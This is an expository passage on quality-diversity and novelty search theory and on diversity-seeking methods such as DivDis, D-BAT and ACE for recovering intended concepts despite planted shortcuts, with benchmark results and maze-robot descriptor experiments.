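A useless solution can still be one mutation away from a good one. Suppose an engineer can place at most r sensors at n possible sites and wants to monitor as much area as possible. An extra sensor never reduces the monitored area, and it adds no more area to a large set of sensors than to a smaller set within it. This second property, diminishing returns, is called submodularity.

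Bossek and Sudholt prove that MAP-Elites, with the number of sensors as the descriptor, finds a set with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value in expected time O(n²(log n + r)). The search first finds the empty set, which stays in its cell because no other set belongs there. From a stored set of j sensors, adding the most useful remaining one closes at least 1/r of the gap to the optimum. After r such additions, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/r)^r of the optimum, which is less than 1/e. Each intermediate set survives because it competes only with sets of the same size.

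Qian and colleagues tested the value of this protection by comparing MAP-Elites with an algorithm that stores the same number of solutions and mutates them in the same way, but always discards the worst one overall. On one instance of the sensor type of problem, the second algorithm needs exponential expected time to reach about half of the optimum. They also analysed set cover, where each set has a weight and the goal is to find the collection with the lowest total weight that includes all of m elements. MAP-Elites finds a collection with at most ln m + 1 times the lowest total weight in polynomial time. On some instances, the second algorithm needs exponential time to find one below 2^(m+1)/m times the lowest total weight. For 20 elements, those factors are about 4 and 105,000.

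These guarantees apply only to the score. A set of sensors that scores 63% of the optimum may share no site with the best set, so if the engineer had one particular arrangement in mind, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the archive will contain it.

The result on minimum spanning trees is stronger. The task is to connect n towns as cheaply as possible with some of m possible roads, and the descriptor is the number of separate pieces in the network. Adding the cheapest road that joins two pieces of the cheapest i-piece network gives the cheapest network with i − 1 pieces, as in Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method for this problem. Bossek and Sudholt show that each step takes at most e × n × m mutations on average. With ten towns and 20 possible roads, the search therefore takes at most about 4,900 mutations on average once the archive holds the empty network, although there are again 1,048,576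 possible networks. The proof assumes that no two roads cost the same, so only one network connects all the towns at the lowest cost. If that network is the intended one, the archive is certain to contain it eventually.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem*, Dang, Neumann and colleagues (2024) study the problem of finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network. Each pair has its own cell. Any section of a shortest path is itself a shortest path, so the search can build longer shortest paths from shorter ones.

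| Version of the search | Bound on expected time to find all shortest paths |
|---|---|
| Mutation only | O(n²Δ max{ℓ, log n}) |
| Mutation, plus joining two stored paths chosen at random | O(n^3.5 √(log n)) |
| Joining only paths that meet end to end | O(n³ log n) |

Here n is the number of points, Δ the largest number of connections at any point, and ℓ the largest number of steps in a shortest path. Dang and colleagues give a network on which the search with mutation alone takes time on the order of n⁴. Conventional algorithms already solve the problem efficiently, so the purpose of the analysis is to understand the search.

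The user in this task wants one route for each pair of places, and the archive has exactly one cell for each pair. But if two routes between the same places are equally short, the archive keeps only the one the search found last, so a user who intended the other would not find it there.

All these proofs rely on a descriptor that someone chose using knowledge of the problem's structure. Bossek and Sudholt leave open what happens when the descriptor doesn't match that structure.

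### Twenty photographs in 21 cells

The bit strings can also represent classifiers. Suppose there are 20 unlabelled photographs, five each of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Each classifier is a string of 20 bits, with a 1 for every photograph it labels "cow". There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible strings, and grouping them by their number of ones gives 21 cells. A full archive keeps 21 strings, or about one in 50,000.

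The animal rule labels ten photographs "cow", and so does the background rule. Both belong in the middle cell, which contains

C(20,10) = 184,756

strings. The exact reverse of the animal rule is there too, so the one string that represents this cell could be wrong about every photograph.

If quality is accuracy on completely correlated source data, the animal rule and the background rule tie, and all 184,756 strings tie if the hypothesis class is flexible enough to combine any labels on the new photographs with a perfect fit to the source data. If the algorithm keeps the first tied string it finds, the chance by symmetry that this is the animal rule is 1 in 184,756. If it keeps the latest, the search may find and store the animal rule, but with a full archive and a mutation rate of 1/20, another string replaces it after about 30 steps on average. These figures assume that mutation flips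 labels directly. Mutating a network's weights would make some labellings much more likely than others, which could raise or lower the chance that the archive holds the animal rule.

If a labelling quirk gives the background rule a slightly higher score on source data, then once the search finds the background rule, it permanently replaces the animal rule. A longer search makes this loss more likely. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines the aim of quality-diversity search as the highest quality for each descriptor value, and an archive that has discarded the animal rule still meets that aim.

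Novelty search has the same problem with this descriptor. If its archive already holds the background rule and novelty is the distance to the single nearest neighbour, the animal rule has a novelty of zero and isn't added.

Sampling behaviours uniformly wouldn't help either. If each count of ones is equally likely, and so is each string with a given count, the chance of drawing the animal rule is 1 in 21 × 184,756, or about 1 in 3.9 million. If all strings are equally likely, the chance is higher, at 1 in 1.05 million. Compared with drawing strings uniformly, sampling by behaviour makes the all-zeros string about 50,000 times more likely, but it makes every string with 7 to 13 ones less likely, and those are 88% of all strings.

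### When full coverage would imply containment

Suppose the search explores a class of solutions that includes the intended solution, c. Filling every cell guarantees a solution within δ of c only if every solution in c's cell is within δ of c. The descriptor must therefore place solutions farther than δ from c in other cells. Any solution that c's cell keeps is then within δ of c.

The number of ones meets this condition for very few strings. With δ = 0.1, which allows two errors in 20 photographs, the condition holds only for the cells with 0, 1, 19 or 20 ones. These cells contain 42 of the 1,048,576 strings, and each of the 42 is a classifier that gives at least 19 of the 20 photographs the same label.

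The alternative is to rely on quality, by requiring every top-scoring solution in c's cell to be within δ of c. The cell may then contain any number of lower-scoring bad rivals, but the search must reach optimal coverage, which can take exponential time. The spanning-tree problem meets the quality requirement because the cheapest network is by definition what the user wants. Accuracy on completely correlated source data doesn't meet it when the shortcut is in the same cell as the intended rule, because both score equally well. Adding a reward for simplicity would help if the intended rule were the simplest in its cell, but would guarantee the wrong result if the shortcut were simpler. A few labelled target photographs could break the tie, but the search would then be using extra information that otherwise enters at the selection step.

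A better descriptor for the photographs counts how many of the ten pictures on grass a classifier labels "cow" and, separately, how many of the ten on sand. Each count ranges from 0 to 10, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 cells, and each of the four familiar rules falls in a different cell.

| Rule | "Cow" labels on grass | "Cow" labels on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 5 | 5 |
| Background | 10 | 0 |
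| Cow AND grass | 5 | 0 |
| Cow OR grass | 10 | 5 |

If the class contains only these four rules, a full archive again contains the intended one. With a flexible network, the animal rule is one of 252² = 63,504 labellings that pick five photographs from each background, and all of them fall in the same cell. Whoever designed the descriptor also had to suspect beforehand that the background might be the shortcut.

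## Image and text experiments with a planted shortcut

Researchers plant a known shortcut in a dataset by making some feature agree with the label on every source example. They train a set of hypotheses, then test the set on labelled target data in which the feature and the intended concept sometimes disagree. The theorems don't establish what gradient descent does with a real network, but these experiments measure it, at least for the concepts the researchers chose.

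### How to plant a shortcut

Waterbirds, a common benchmark, consists of pictures of waterbirds and land birds pasted onto photographs of water and land. In the original training set, most birds appear on the matching background, but 240 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land or a land bird on water. Lee and colleagues removed these exceptions to make Waterbirds-CC, in which bird type and background are completely correlated in the training set. The unlabelled target images still include all four combinations, and the bird and background don't match in about half of them.

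Lee and colleagues did the same with celebrity photographs (CelebA-CC) and with pairs of sentences (MultiNLI-CC). In the sentence task, a classifier has to recognise when one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never". Other tests join two small images. Shah and colleagues built MNIST-CIFAR by stacking a digit above a car or a truck. Pagliardini and colleagues paired digits with pictures of coats and dresses. They also coloured digits by value, so that every 1 was pink and every 5 was orange.

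Papers report either average accuracy on target data or worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations. On Waterbirds-CC, a perfect background classifier averages about 50% but scores 0% in the worst group, because it mislabels every waterbird on land. Random guessing scores 50% on both measures. Average accuracy matches the definition of containment, while worst-group accuracy is stricter.

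### Early successes

The simplest test uses the square from the rotating-boundary example, with target points in all four quadrants. The admissible lines, those that fit the source data, pass through its centre at angles within a 90-degree range. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with 20 linear heads and plotted the boundaries, which spread across the admissible lines. If 20 lines divided that range evenly, every admissible line would agree with one of them on at least about 98% of the square. Such coverage is feasible because the angle alone specifies each admissible line, whereas image classifiers have no such simple description.

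The goal of the image experiments is to find one concept rather than cover the set. Each experiment uses two hypotheses, and someone has to choose between them using target labels.

| Task | Ordinary training | Chosen hypothesis | Labels for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, worst group (DivDis) | 34.8% (ensemble of two) | 82.4% | 16 target images |
| MNIST-CIFAR (DivDis) | about 50% | over 75% | 1 target image |
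| Coloured digits (D-BAT) | 12.3% | 90.2% | A validation set with random colours |
| Digit and clothing (D-BAT) | 52.9% | 94.8% | A validation set with random digits |
| MNIST-CIFAR (D-BAT) | 50.0% | 73.3% | A validation set with random digits |

All the figures for chosen hypotheses therefore describe the better of two, and a user without target labels could not reproduce them. But the labels don't explain the improvement. When Lee and colleagues applied the DivDis selection step to the ordinary ensemble on Waterbirds-CC, its score rose only from 34.8% to 36.0%, because neither of its members was a good bird classifier.

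Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods that learned from up to 128 labelled target images. One added the images to ordinary training, and the other used them to refit the last layer of a trained network. DivDis did better with four labels, which is plausible only if one of its heads was already close to the intended concept. Methods that give extra weight to exceptions to the shortcut also failed on Waterbirds-CC, which has no exceptions. Two of them, JTT and Group DRO, scored 26.5% and 47.1% in the worst group.

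The chosen DivDis head averages 87.6% accuracy on Waterbirds-CC, so the set contains the bird concept to within an error of 0.124. That is far better than a pure background classifier, which would be wrong on about half of the target images because the mix rate is about 0.5. The MNIST-CIFAR results are weaker, with the best hypothesis at 75% accuracy, halfway between a digit classifier and a perfect photograph classifier. Still, the heads seem to use different evidence. Lee and colleagues mapped which regions of several images mattered to each head, and found that one depended on the digit and the other on the photograph.

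DivDis also improved worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI-CC, from 22.8% to 71.5%, and on three of four pairs of celebrity attributes. On the fourth pair, where the label was wavy hair and the planted shortcut was high cheekbones, worst-group accuracy was 71.9% with ordinary training and only 67.1% with DivDis. Apparently the ordinarily trained model had already learned a good deal about hair, and DivDis lost some of this by forcing its two heads to differ.

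D-BAT's results held only partly when the unlabelled images came from a different distribution than the test images. For the coloured digits, Pagliardini and colleagues trained and tested on the digits 0 to 4 and used the digits 5 to 9, in random colours, as unlabelled data. Accuracy was 90.1%, against 27.1% for ordinary training. With digits and clothing, replacing coats and dresses in the unlabelled images with other garments lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 89.0%. On MNIST-CIFAR, using unlabelled images that showed frogs, cats and other things, but no cars or trucks, lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 58.0%. The second model may have learned to tell frogs from vehicles and to disagree with the first model only on the frogs, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

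### Four features at once

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues planted more than one shortcut by using collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. Each part perfectly predicted the label in the source data. They then tested the heads on collages in which the four parts were unrelated, and recorded the best head's accuracy for each part.

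| Part of the collage | Upper bound | Best of two heads | Best of four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| House number | 89.7% | 66.5% | 75.1% |
| Clothing | 77.4% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Photograph | 68.7% | 51.5% | 53.4% |

Chance accuracy is 50%, so the four heads learned the digit almost perfectly, learned the house number and the clothing in part, and largely failed to learn the photograph. If the designers had intended the photograph, the set would not have contained a usable version of their concept. There were as many heads as planted features, so a shortage of heads does not explain this failure.

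Each part of these collages is only 8 pixels wide, which makes the photographs hard to recognise even for a network that has nothing else to use. Doubling the resolution didn't help, as the best of four heads then scored 52.7% on photographs. An earlier method by Teney and colleagues makes separate networks respond to different parts of the input. With 16 networks, it did better on the original photographs, scoring 58.4%, but it failed when the networks shared internal features. Both methods had the most trouble recovering the feature that was hardest to learn.

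### What happens away from the preferred mix rate

The 2022 tests mostly used one mixture of target data per task, but Benoit and colleagues varied the mixture. On MNIST-CIFAR, they changed how often a zero appeared with a truck or a one with a car in the unlabelled images, and kept the test images balanced. Their oracle always picks the best hypothesis in the set, so any drop in accuracy comes from the set itself.

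D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, as Benoit and colleagues' proposition about rotating boundaries predicts for straight ones. At other rates, a method's performance fell by up to 30 percentage points. The same trend appeared with digits and clothing. Adjusting the weight on disagreement didn't prevent the drop, even when the researchers chose the best weight for each mix rate using balanced, labelled validation data, which a user wouldn't normally have.

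An earlier disagreement about the two methods also depended on the mix rate, because each group had tested its own method at a rate that suited it. In the paper that introduced D-BAT, Pagliardini and colleagues argued that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. They tested it on points in a plane and found that it favoured a diagonal boundary over the correct vertical one. But they had drawn their unlabelled points only from the two disputed quadrants, which gives a mix rate of 1. Lee and colleagues drew theirs from all four quadrants, and the two DivDis heads recovered both the horizontal and the vertical boundary.

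The effect is much smaller on more realistic images. Benoit and colleagues repeated the test on celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the intended concept and gender as the shortcut. As the mix rate fell from 1 to 0.5, D-BAT's average accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, while the version of DivDis that trains one model at a time rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. Both changes were in the expected direction but smaller than two points, and D-BAT was no better than DivDis even at a mix rate of 1, which favours D-BAT. At a mix rate of zero, where the unlabelled photographs can't separate the concepts, the two methods scored 74.6% and 73.2%. Average accuracy can hide large errors in small groups, so these figures probably understate the effect. They also show that not every dataset produces a 30-point drop.

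### The choice of network

The learning algorithm supplies the bias that the diversity term lacks, so changing the network should change which hypotheses the search finds. Benoit and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-CC with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. A pretrained network has already learned from another dataset, in this case the photographs in ImageNet. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of D-BAT's second model and of the better of two DivDis heads for six of the combinations.

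| Network | Pretraining on ImageNet | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer | With labels | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer | Without labels (MAE) | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| Vision transformer | Without labels (DINO) | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Without labels (MoCo-v2) | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 15.0% | 25.0% |

The second-best network scores about 10 points lower than the best with D-BAT and 21 points lower with DivDis. The second-best network differs between the two methods, and the best network on Waterbirds-CC is not the best on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects. A network's accuracy on ImageNet also doesn't predict how well it will do. The MAE transformer was the most accurate on ImageNet, but it trailed the best network by 12 points with D-BAT and by more than 30 with DivDis.

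The original papers used ResNet-50 with labelled pretraining for Waterbirds, which was the most favourable choice on this list. ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, so the network learned to recognise birds before it saw any source examples. That may be much of why the bird concept was easy to find. Without pretraining, both methods had worst-group accuracy below chance.

Even the favourable combination is sensitive to details of the setup. DivDis reached 82.4% in the experiments of Lee and colleagues but 70.5% in those of Benoit and colleagues. To test both methods under the same conditions, Benoit and colleagues switched off the random image alterations that DivDis uses by default and used a different build of the dataset.

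The wrong hypotheses were not random, since retrained copies of a network agreed on them almost as much as on the intended concept. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this agreement was 0.82 for the hypotheses from D-BAT and 0.81 for those from DivDis, compared with 0.83 for the intended concept and 0.63 for a random labelling of the new images. Yet the D-BAT and DivDis hypotheses matched the intended concept on only 60.1% and 57.3% of the test images. Evidently, networks can learn many rules consistently, and most of them are not the one the designers intend.

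### More hypotheses

Adding more hypotheses did not make up for a poor choice of network when Benoit and colleagues took the second-best network for each method and raised the number of hypotheses from two to five. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's second model scored 57.1% in the worst group. The third, fourth and fifth scored 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5%, so the best score in the set stayed at 57.1%. The best DivDis head scored 49.4%, 51.7%, 49.6% and 48.4% with two, three, four and five heads, and these differences are within the noise.

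Adding a model to a D-BAT ensemble doesn't change the earlier models, so the best member can't get worse. DivDis trains all its heads together, so adding heads can make the best one worse. Benoit and colleagues tried up to 64 heads on the most favourable network, and the best head's accuracy fell as the number grew. They tentatively suggest that with more than about eight heads, training no longer minimises the mutual information well, because the loss averages over every pair and 64 heads make 2,016 pairs. A loss that targets the most similar pair might do better. They did not test D-BAT at that size because training so many separate networks would take too much computation.

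The 20 linear heads in the plane and the four heads on collages show that extra hypotheses can help. But the admissible set in the plane is tiny, and the collages had four planted features, one for each head to learn. Waterbirds-CC has no further planted feature for a third head to learn. If the first two heads both miss the bird, nothing in the loss directs the third towards it.

### Reversing the result by changing only the unlabelled images

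The mix rate and the choice of network are linked problems. Benoit and colleagues kept the source data fixed and found that changing only the unlabelled images changed which network succeeded.

Benoit and colleagues began with CIFAR-10 and defined the intended concept by dividing its ten classes into two groups of five. Aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer had one label, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks had the other. They then needed a shortcut for each of two architectures. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network not designed specifically for images, and the other was ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Atanov and colleagues had earlier used optimisation to search for labellings that a given architecture learns easily, whether or not they match any human category. Benoit and colleagues took one such labelling for each architecture and made sure that each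 network learned its labelling more readily than the intended concept.

For source data they kept about 12,000 images on which all three rules agree. An MLP trained on these images learns the MLP shortcut, and a ResNet-18 learns the ResNet shortcut. Then they built two sets of unlabelled images, each with about 24,000 members:

- In one set, the MLP shortcut contradicts the intended concept on every image, while the ResNet shortcut contradicts it on half.
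- In the other, the ResNet shortcut contradicts the intended concept on every image, while the MLP shortcut contradicts it on half.

D-BAT works best when its first model is wrong about every unlabelled image, because the second model then only has to reverse the first model's predictions. With the unlabelled set that contradicts the MLP shortcut, D-BAT's accuracy was 89.2% for the MLP and 56.7% for ResNet-18. With the other set, it was 55.4% for the MLP and 77.0% for ResNet-18. When Benoit and colleagues moved from one set to the other in small steps, the accuracies changed roughly linearly.

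The pattern was weaker with a second pair of architectures. On the set that suited the vision transformer, it scored 76.4% and ResNet-18 scored 58.1%. On the other set, the transformer scored 68.1%, still well above chance, and ResNet-18 scored 79.0%.

Benoit and colleagues compare the construction to an adversarial attack, because they used full knowledge of each network to make it fail. We shouldn't expect natural data to be this unfavourable. They also ran the experiment only with D-BAT, because the DivDis loss makes such a targeted test hard to design. Still, the experiment shows that the mix rate depends on which shortcut a network learns. Both networks saw the same unlabelled images, but the mix rate between shortcut and intended concept was 1 for one network and 0.5 for the other. A user therefore can't calculate the rate from the data, even with every target label, without knowing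 what the first model learned.

### ACE across mix rates

By 2025, the known weakness was that each method relied on an unstated mix rate. Daniels and colleagues designed ACE to rely on a stated lower bound on that rate instead. They compared it with DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six tasks: points in a plane, digits with clothing, MNIST-CIFAR, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a two-class version of MultiNLI-CC. For each task they built target data with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and they ran every combination three times. All methods had two hypotheses. They tested ACE with lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5.

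With a bound of 0.5, ACE outperformed every other method at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but did poorly at lower rates. With a bound of 0.1, it was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. Both weaknesses are as one would expect from the proofs about the bound. DivDis and D-BAT again peaked at mix rates of about 0.5 and 1, respectively. ACE therefore widens the range of conditions in which diversity-seeking search works, provided that the user's bound is valid and not far below the true rate.

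For the main score in this comparison, Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data to match each head to a concept, then averaged accuracy over the intended concept and the shortcut. This differs slightly from measuring containment, because a set that captures the bird perfectly and the background badly loses points even though it contains what the designers want. DivDis was somewhat like this on the waterbird and celebrity images, where it was more accurate on the intended concept than on the shortcut, even though ordinary training favours the shortcut. Part of ACE's lead therefore comes from recovering the shortcut as well as the intended concept. On the three realistic datasets, ACE with a bound of 0.5 still had roughly the best worst-group accuracy for the intended concept alone.

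The user also has to choose a version of ACE. Daniels and colleagues used separate bounds for the two disagreement groups on the simple tasks, where the groups are equally large, and a combined ranking on the realistic tasks, where the groups differ in size. One group makes up 40% of the unlabelled waterbird images and the other 10%. Swapping the two versions made results significantly worse on both kinds of task. Choosing correctly therefore requires some idea of how balanced the groups are, which the source labels don't provide.

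### When some source examples break the correlation

Daniels and colleagues also trained on the original Waterbirds dataset, which keeps the 240 exceptions. These make the problem easier because the labels fit the bird slightly better than the background. The accuracies below again rely on labelled test data to assign the heads.

| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
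|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |

ACE with the higher bound and DivDis are too close to rank on the bird, because the worst-group figure for DivDis varied by about 8 points between runs. ACE is clearly better on the background.

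D-BAT's result is odd because Pagliardini and colleagues had reported an average of 88.7% for it on the same dataset, nearly 30 points higher. The two groups trained it very differently. Pagliardini and colleagues ran 300 passes through the data and chose a disagreement weight of 0.0001 by its accuracy on labelled validation images with the same mixture as the target data. Daniels and colleagues ran five passes, split between the two models, and chose a weight of 0.15 without using target labels. D-BAT may need long training or target labels for tuning. We can't tell which from these two papers, but a need for target labels would matter more, because the method is for people who have few of them.

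Daniels and colleagues suspect that training models in sequence is a weakness because the first model blends bird and background. Their results support this: when they gave the first model labels for the background, D-BAT's average accuracy on the bird rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, although accuracy on the worst group was still only 50.3%. Supplying these labels also requires the user to already know what the shortcut is.

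### Tuning and the mix rate without target labels

Lee and colleagues argue that users can tune DivDis on source data alone. They tried a grid of loss weights on the original Waterbirds, and the settings with the best source accuracy also had nearly the best worst-group accuracy on target data. This can work when the source data include exceptions to the correlation between bird and background. When the correlation is complete, a classifier that uses only the background has perfect source accuracy, so Daniels and colleagues expected source accuracy to stop predicting target accuracy. In their tests, source validation loss was unrelated to DivDis's target accuracy, and for ACE, lower source loss went with worse target accuracy.

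The total validation loss, which also includes the loss on held-out unlabelled images, tracked ACE's target accuracy almost perfectly. For DivDis and D-BAT, it tracked accuracy well only when the mix rate matched the one their losses assume. Daniels and colleagues used the total loss to set all of ACE's training options, so setting them did not depend on target labels, although matching heads to concepts did.

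Daniels and colleagues use the same quantity to estimate the mix rate, by looking for the bound at which the loss begins to climb. On the four image datasets, they trained ACE over a grid of settings for the total bound and the smaller group's bound, and smoothed the resulting losses into a map. They then took the highest bound at which the loss stayed within a 20% cutoff. This gave reasonable bounds, but they had chosen the cutoff knowing the true mix rates and test accuracies for these datasets. They leave to future work whether the same cutoff suits other datasets and networks. The procedure also requires many training runs.

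Even with a better cutoff, a low validation loss would mean only that the heads fit the source labels and disagree confidently on enough target images. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE's heads can disagree through unrelated features, and the loss can't reveal when this happens. Two heads that differ over the brightness of a photograph could reach the same low loss as two that separate bird from background. In these experiments low loss and high accuracy went together, probably because the planted features varied most prominently. Daniels and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that keeps the network's internal features similar on source and target images, which would make it harder for the heads to exploit differences between the two collections.

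### What a planted shortcut can't test

In all these experiments, the people who built the target data knew the intended concept. They included every combination of bird and background, or digit and photograph, so the unlabelled images separated the concept from the shortcut. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut has to collect images that happen to break it. Knowing the concept also lets the experimenters recognise failure. The better head of one transformer trained with DivDis scored 11.2% in the worst group, and such a run may still look fine on source data. A few target labels would probably reveal that both heads are bad, but they would not supply the missing concept.

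Except for the collages, each of these image and text tasks has one planted shortcut that competes with the intended concept. The search then only has to find the one prominent feature that ordinary training missed, and two hypotheses can be enough. Real photographs have many features that could predict a label, and DivDis failed on one feature even in the collages, which have only four.

The intended concept in each of these two-part tasks is also a single feature, never a combination. On balanced MNIST-CIFAR images, a set with one perfect digit classifier and one perfect photograph classifier has a best score of 100% if the intended concept is the photograph. If the intended concept is "a one above a truck", each classifier is wrong on a quarter of the images, so the best score is 75%. Researchers could measure this on networks they have already trained by relabelling the target images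 according to AND and OR and rescoring every head.

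## Maze and robot experiments on the choice of behaviour descriptor

In the image experiments, the unlabelled photographs determined which differences between hypotheses mattered. Novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms use a behaviour descriptor instead. Mazes are a good place to test a descriptor because the experimenters know where the exit is and can check whether the search has found it, without rewarding the search for approaching it.

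A diversity-seeking search can miss the goal in four ways. The descriptor may not distinguish the goal, or a necessary step towards it, from other behaviours. There may be too many behaviours to explore. Small changes to earlier solutions may not lead to the goal. Or the search may produce the right solution and then discard it.

### Rewarding a robot for ending somewhere new

Lehman and Stanley simulated a robot with a rough compass that points to the exit and six sensors that measure the distance to nearby walls. A neural network turns these readings into movements. In both of their main mazes, dead ends lead close to the exit. In the harder one, the search has to explore places much farther from the exit before it can find a way through.

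The maze experiments used the same evolutionary algorithm with three kinds of reward. Fitness search favoured robots that ended near the exit. Novelty search favoured robots that ended far from where earlier ones had, so its behaviour descriptor was the final position. A control gave every robot a random score. A run succeeded if some robot ended within five units of the exit.

| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness search | Random scores |
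|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

The enclosed mazes are a favourable case for containment. The descriptor has only two dimensions, and the walls limit both. Any robot that ends at the exit counts as a solution, whatever its route, so all the solutions have nearly the same descriptor and all other robots have different ones. If the designers had wanted a particular route, these counts wouldn't show whether the search had found it.

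For a two-legged walking robot, Lehman and Stanley used a longer descriptor, the robot's position after each second of a 15-second trial, because two different gaits can reach the same spot. Averaged over 50 runs, the best robot in each run walked 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with fitness search. The longest walk from novelty search was 13.7 metres, so the controllers can express a gait that good, but the best walk in an average run was less than a third as long. If the designers had intended that particular gait, most runs would have missed it.

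### Descriptors that merge the wrong behaviours

Merging behaviours isn't always harmful. Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the hard maze and gave the same descriptor to all robots that ended in the same square. This merged nearby endpoints but still distinguished distant ones. Of the 24 grids they tried, only the two coarsest, with four and 16 squares, slowed the search much. The search was slowest with the 16-square grid, but it still solved the maze after about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times as many as with exact positions.

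They then used the robot's distance from the exit as the descriptor, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. This descriptor merges all robots that end on the same circle around the exit. Only the exit has distance zero, so the goal stays distinct, but the steps towards it are merged with dead ends. Once some robot has stopped in a dead end 50 units from the exit, a robot 50 units away on the right path is no longer novel.

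Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, directly compared good and bad merging. In their simplest test, a solution is a point on a 100 by 100 grid. It starts in one corner, the goal is the opposite corner, and each mutation moves the point by at most three squares along each axis. With the point's position as the descriptor, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average to reach the goal.

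They then halved the number of distinct descriptors by folding the grid along a diagonal, so that each position shared a descriptor with its mirror image:

- Folding along the diagonal from start to goal merges positions with equal prospects of reaching the goal. The average fell to 27,427 evaluations.
- Folding along the other diagonal merges the start with the goal. The search succeeded in only 6 of 70 runs, although each had two million evaluations.

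The second fold fails because every position in the far half of the grid has the same descriptor as one in the near half. By the time the search reaches the middle, it has already encountered most of the descriptors in the far half, so positions there score low on novelty.

To explain such results, Kistemaker and Whiteson define a solution's descendant fitness probability as the probability that a descendant of the solution has fitness f after K generations of mutation. They propose that two solutions should share a descriptor only if these probabilities are similar. The definition helps to explain a success or failure afterwards, but it doesn't help to choose a descriptor, because computing the probabilities requires the fitness of every possible solution. Someone who had those values would not need to search. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard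 as solving the original problem.

Even in mazes, the right descriptor isn't obvious. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared a descriptor that recorded only the robot's final position with one that recorded its position at eight moments. The final position worked better in the medium maze, and the two did equally well in the hard maze. In a third maze, which had many narrow corridors, the final position did much worse. Many robots got stuck in the corridors, so very different controllers ended at nearly the same points. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest that a robot's whole path may matter for what its descendants can do in that maze, but they find the result puzzling.

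### Too many behaviours to explore

When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard maze, the exit still had its own descriptor, but novelty search's success rate fell from 39 of 40 runs to 5 of 100. A robot could now leave the maze and enter unlimited empty space, where a slightly different direction always led somewhere new. The search could therefore keep finding novel behaviours without finding any way around walls. Fitness search solved this maze in only 2 of 100 runs, so replacing novelty with fitness would not have helped.

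Irrelevant measurements enlarge the space in a similar way. In Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid test, each solution had three extra points whose positions had no bearing on the goal. Including two of them in the descriptor raised the number of possible descriptors from 10,000 to 10^12, and 21 of 70 runs failed. Including all three raised it to 10^16, and 29 runs failed.

A long descriptor doesn't always have this effect. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per trial, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They suggest that starting with small networks and simple behaviours helped. Kistemaker and Whiteson offer another explanation, that a robot's earlier positions in the hard maze correlate strongly with its final one, so the extra numbers add few new distinctions. The correlation is weaker in the medium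 maze, where the longer descriptor did slow the search. The number of behaviours that solutions actually produce seems to matter more than the length of the descriptor.

In some tasks, a short summary of behaviour is enough for novelty search to succeed. Gomes (2013) found that novelty search with a simple descriptor summarising the whole simulation could solve a task in which a group of robots shares one battery charger.

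Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, point to earlier evidence that novelty search does poorly when the behaviour space is vast or has dimensions unrelated to the task. To address this, they score each controller on fitness as well as novelty, and favour controllers that no other controller beats on one score without losing on the other. They tested this on the battery task, a task in which a group of robots must all pass through a gate before it closes, and a task in which three predators chase a prey.

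They also tried to rely less on the designer's intuition. The designer lists the objects in the task and their properties, and a program derives features such as the size of each group and the distances between groups. The resulting descriptors had 21 to 27 numbers, compared with four in the hand-written descriptors for the same tasks. Another version gave more weight to features that shared more information with the fitness score.

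All the combinations of novelty and fitness did better than fitness alone. The hand-written descriptors were slightly better than the weighted automatic ones in two tasks, and the weighting significantly changed the best fitness in only one task. The weighting also affected where the search went. In the battery task, the unweighted version explored a region of behaviours that every other version barely explored.

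An added objective helps only if it expresses what the designers want, and accuracy on completely correlated source data does not. Weighting features by their relation to fitness could even do harm, because a feature that separates two equally fit solutions may carry no information about fitness. It would then get the lowest weight, even though the search depends on it.

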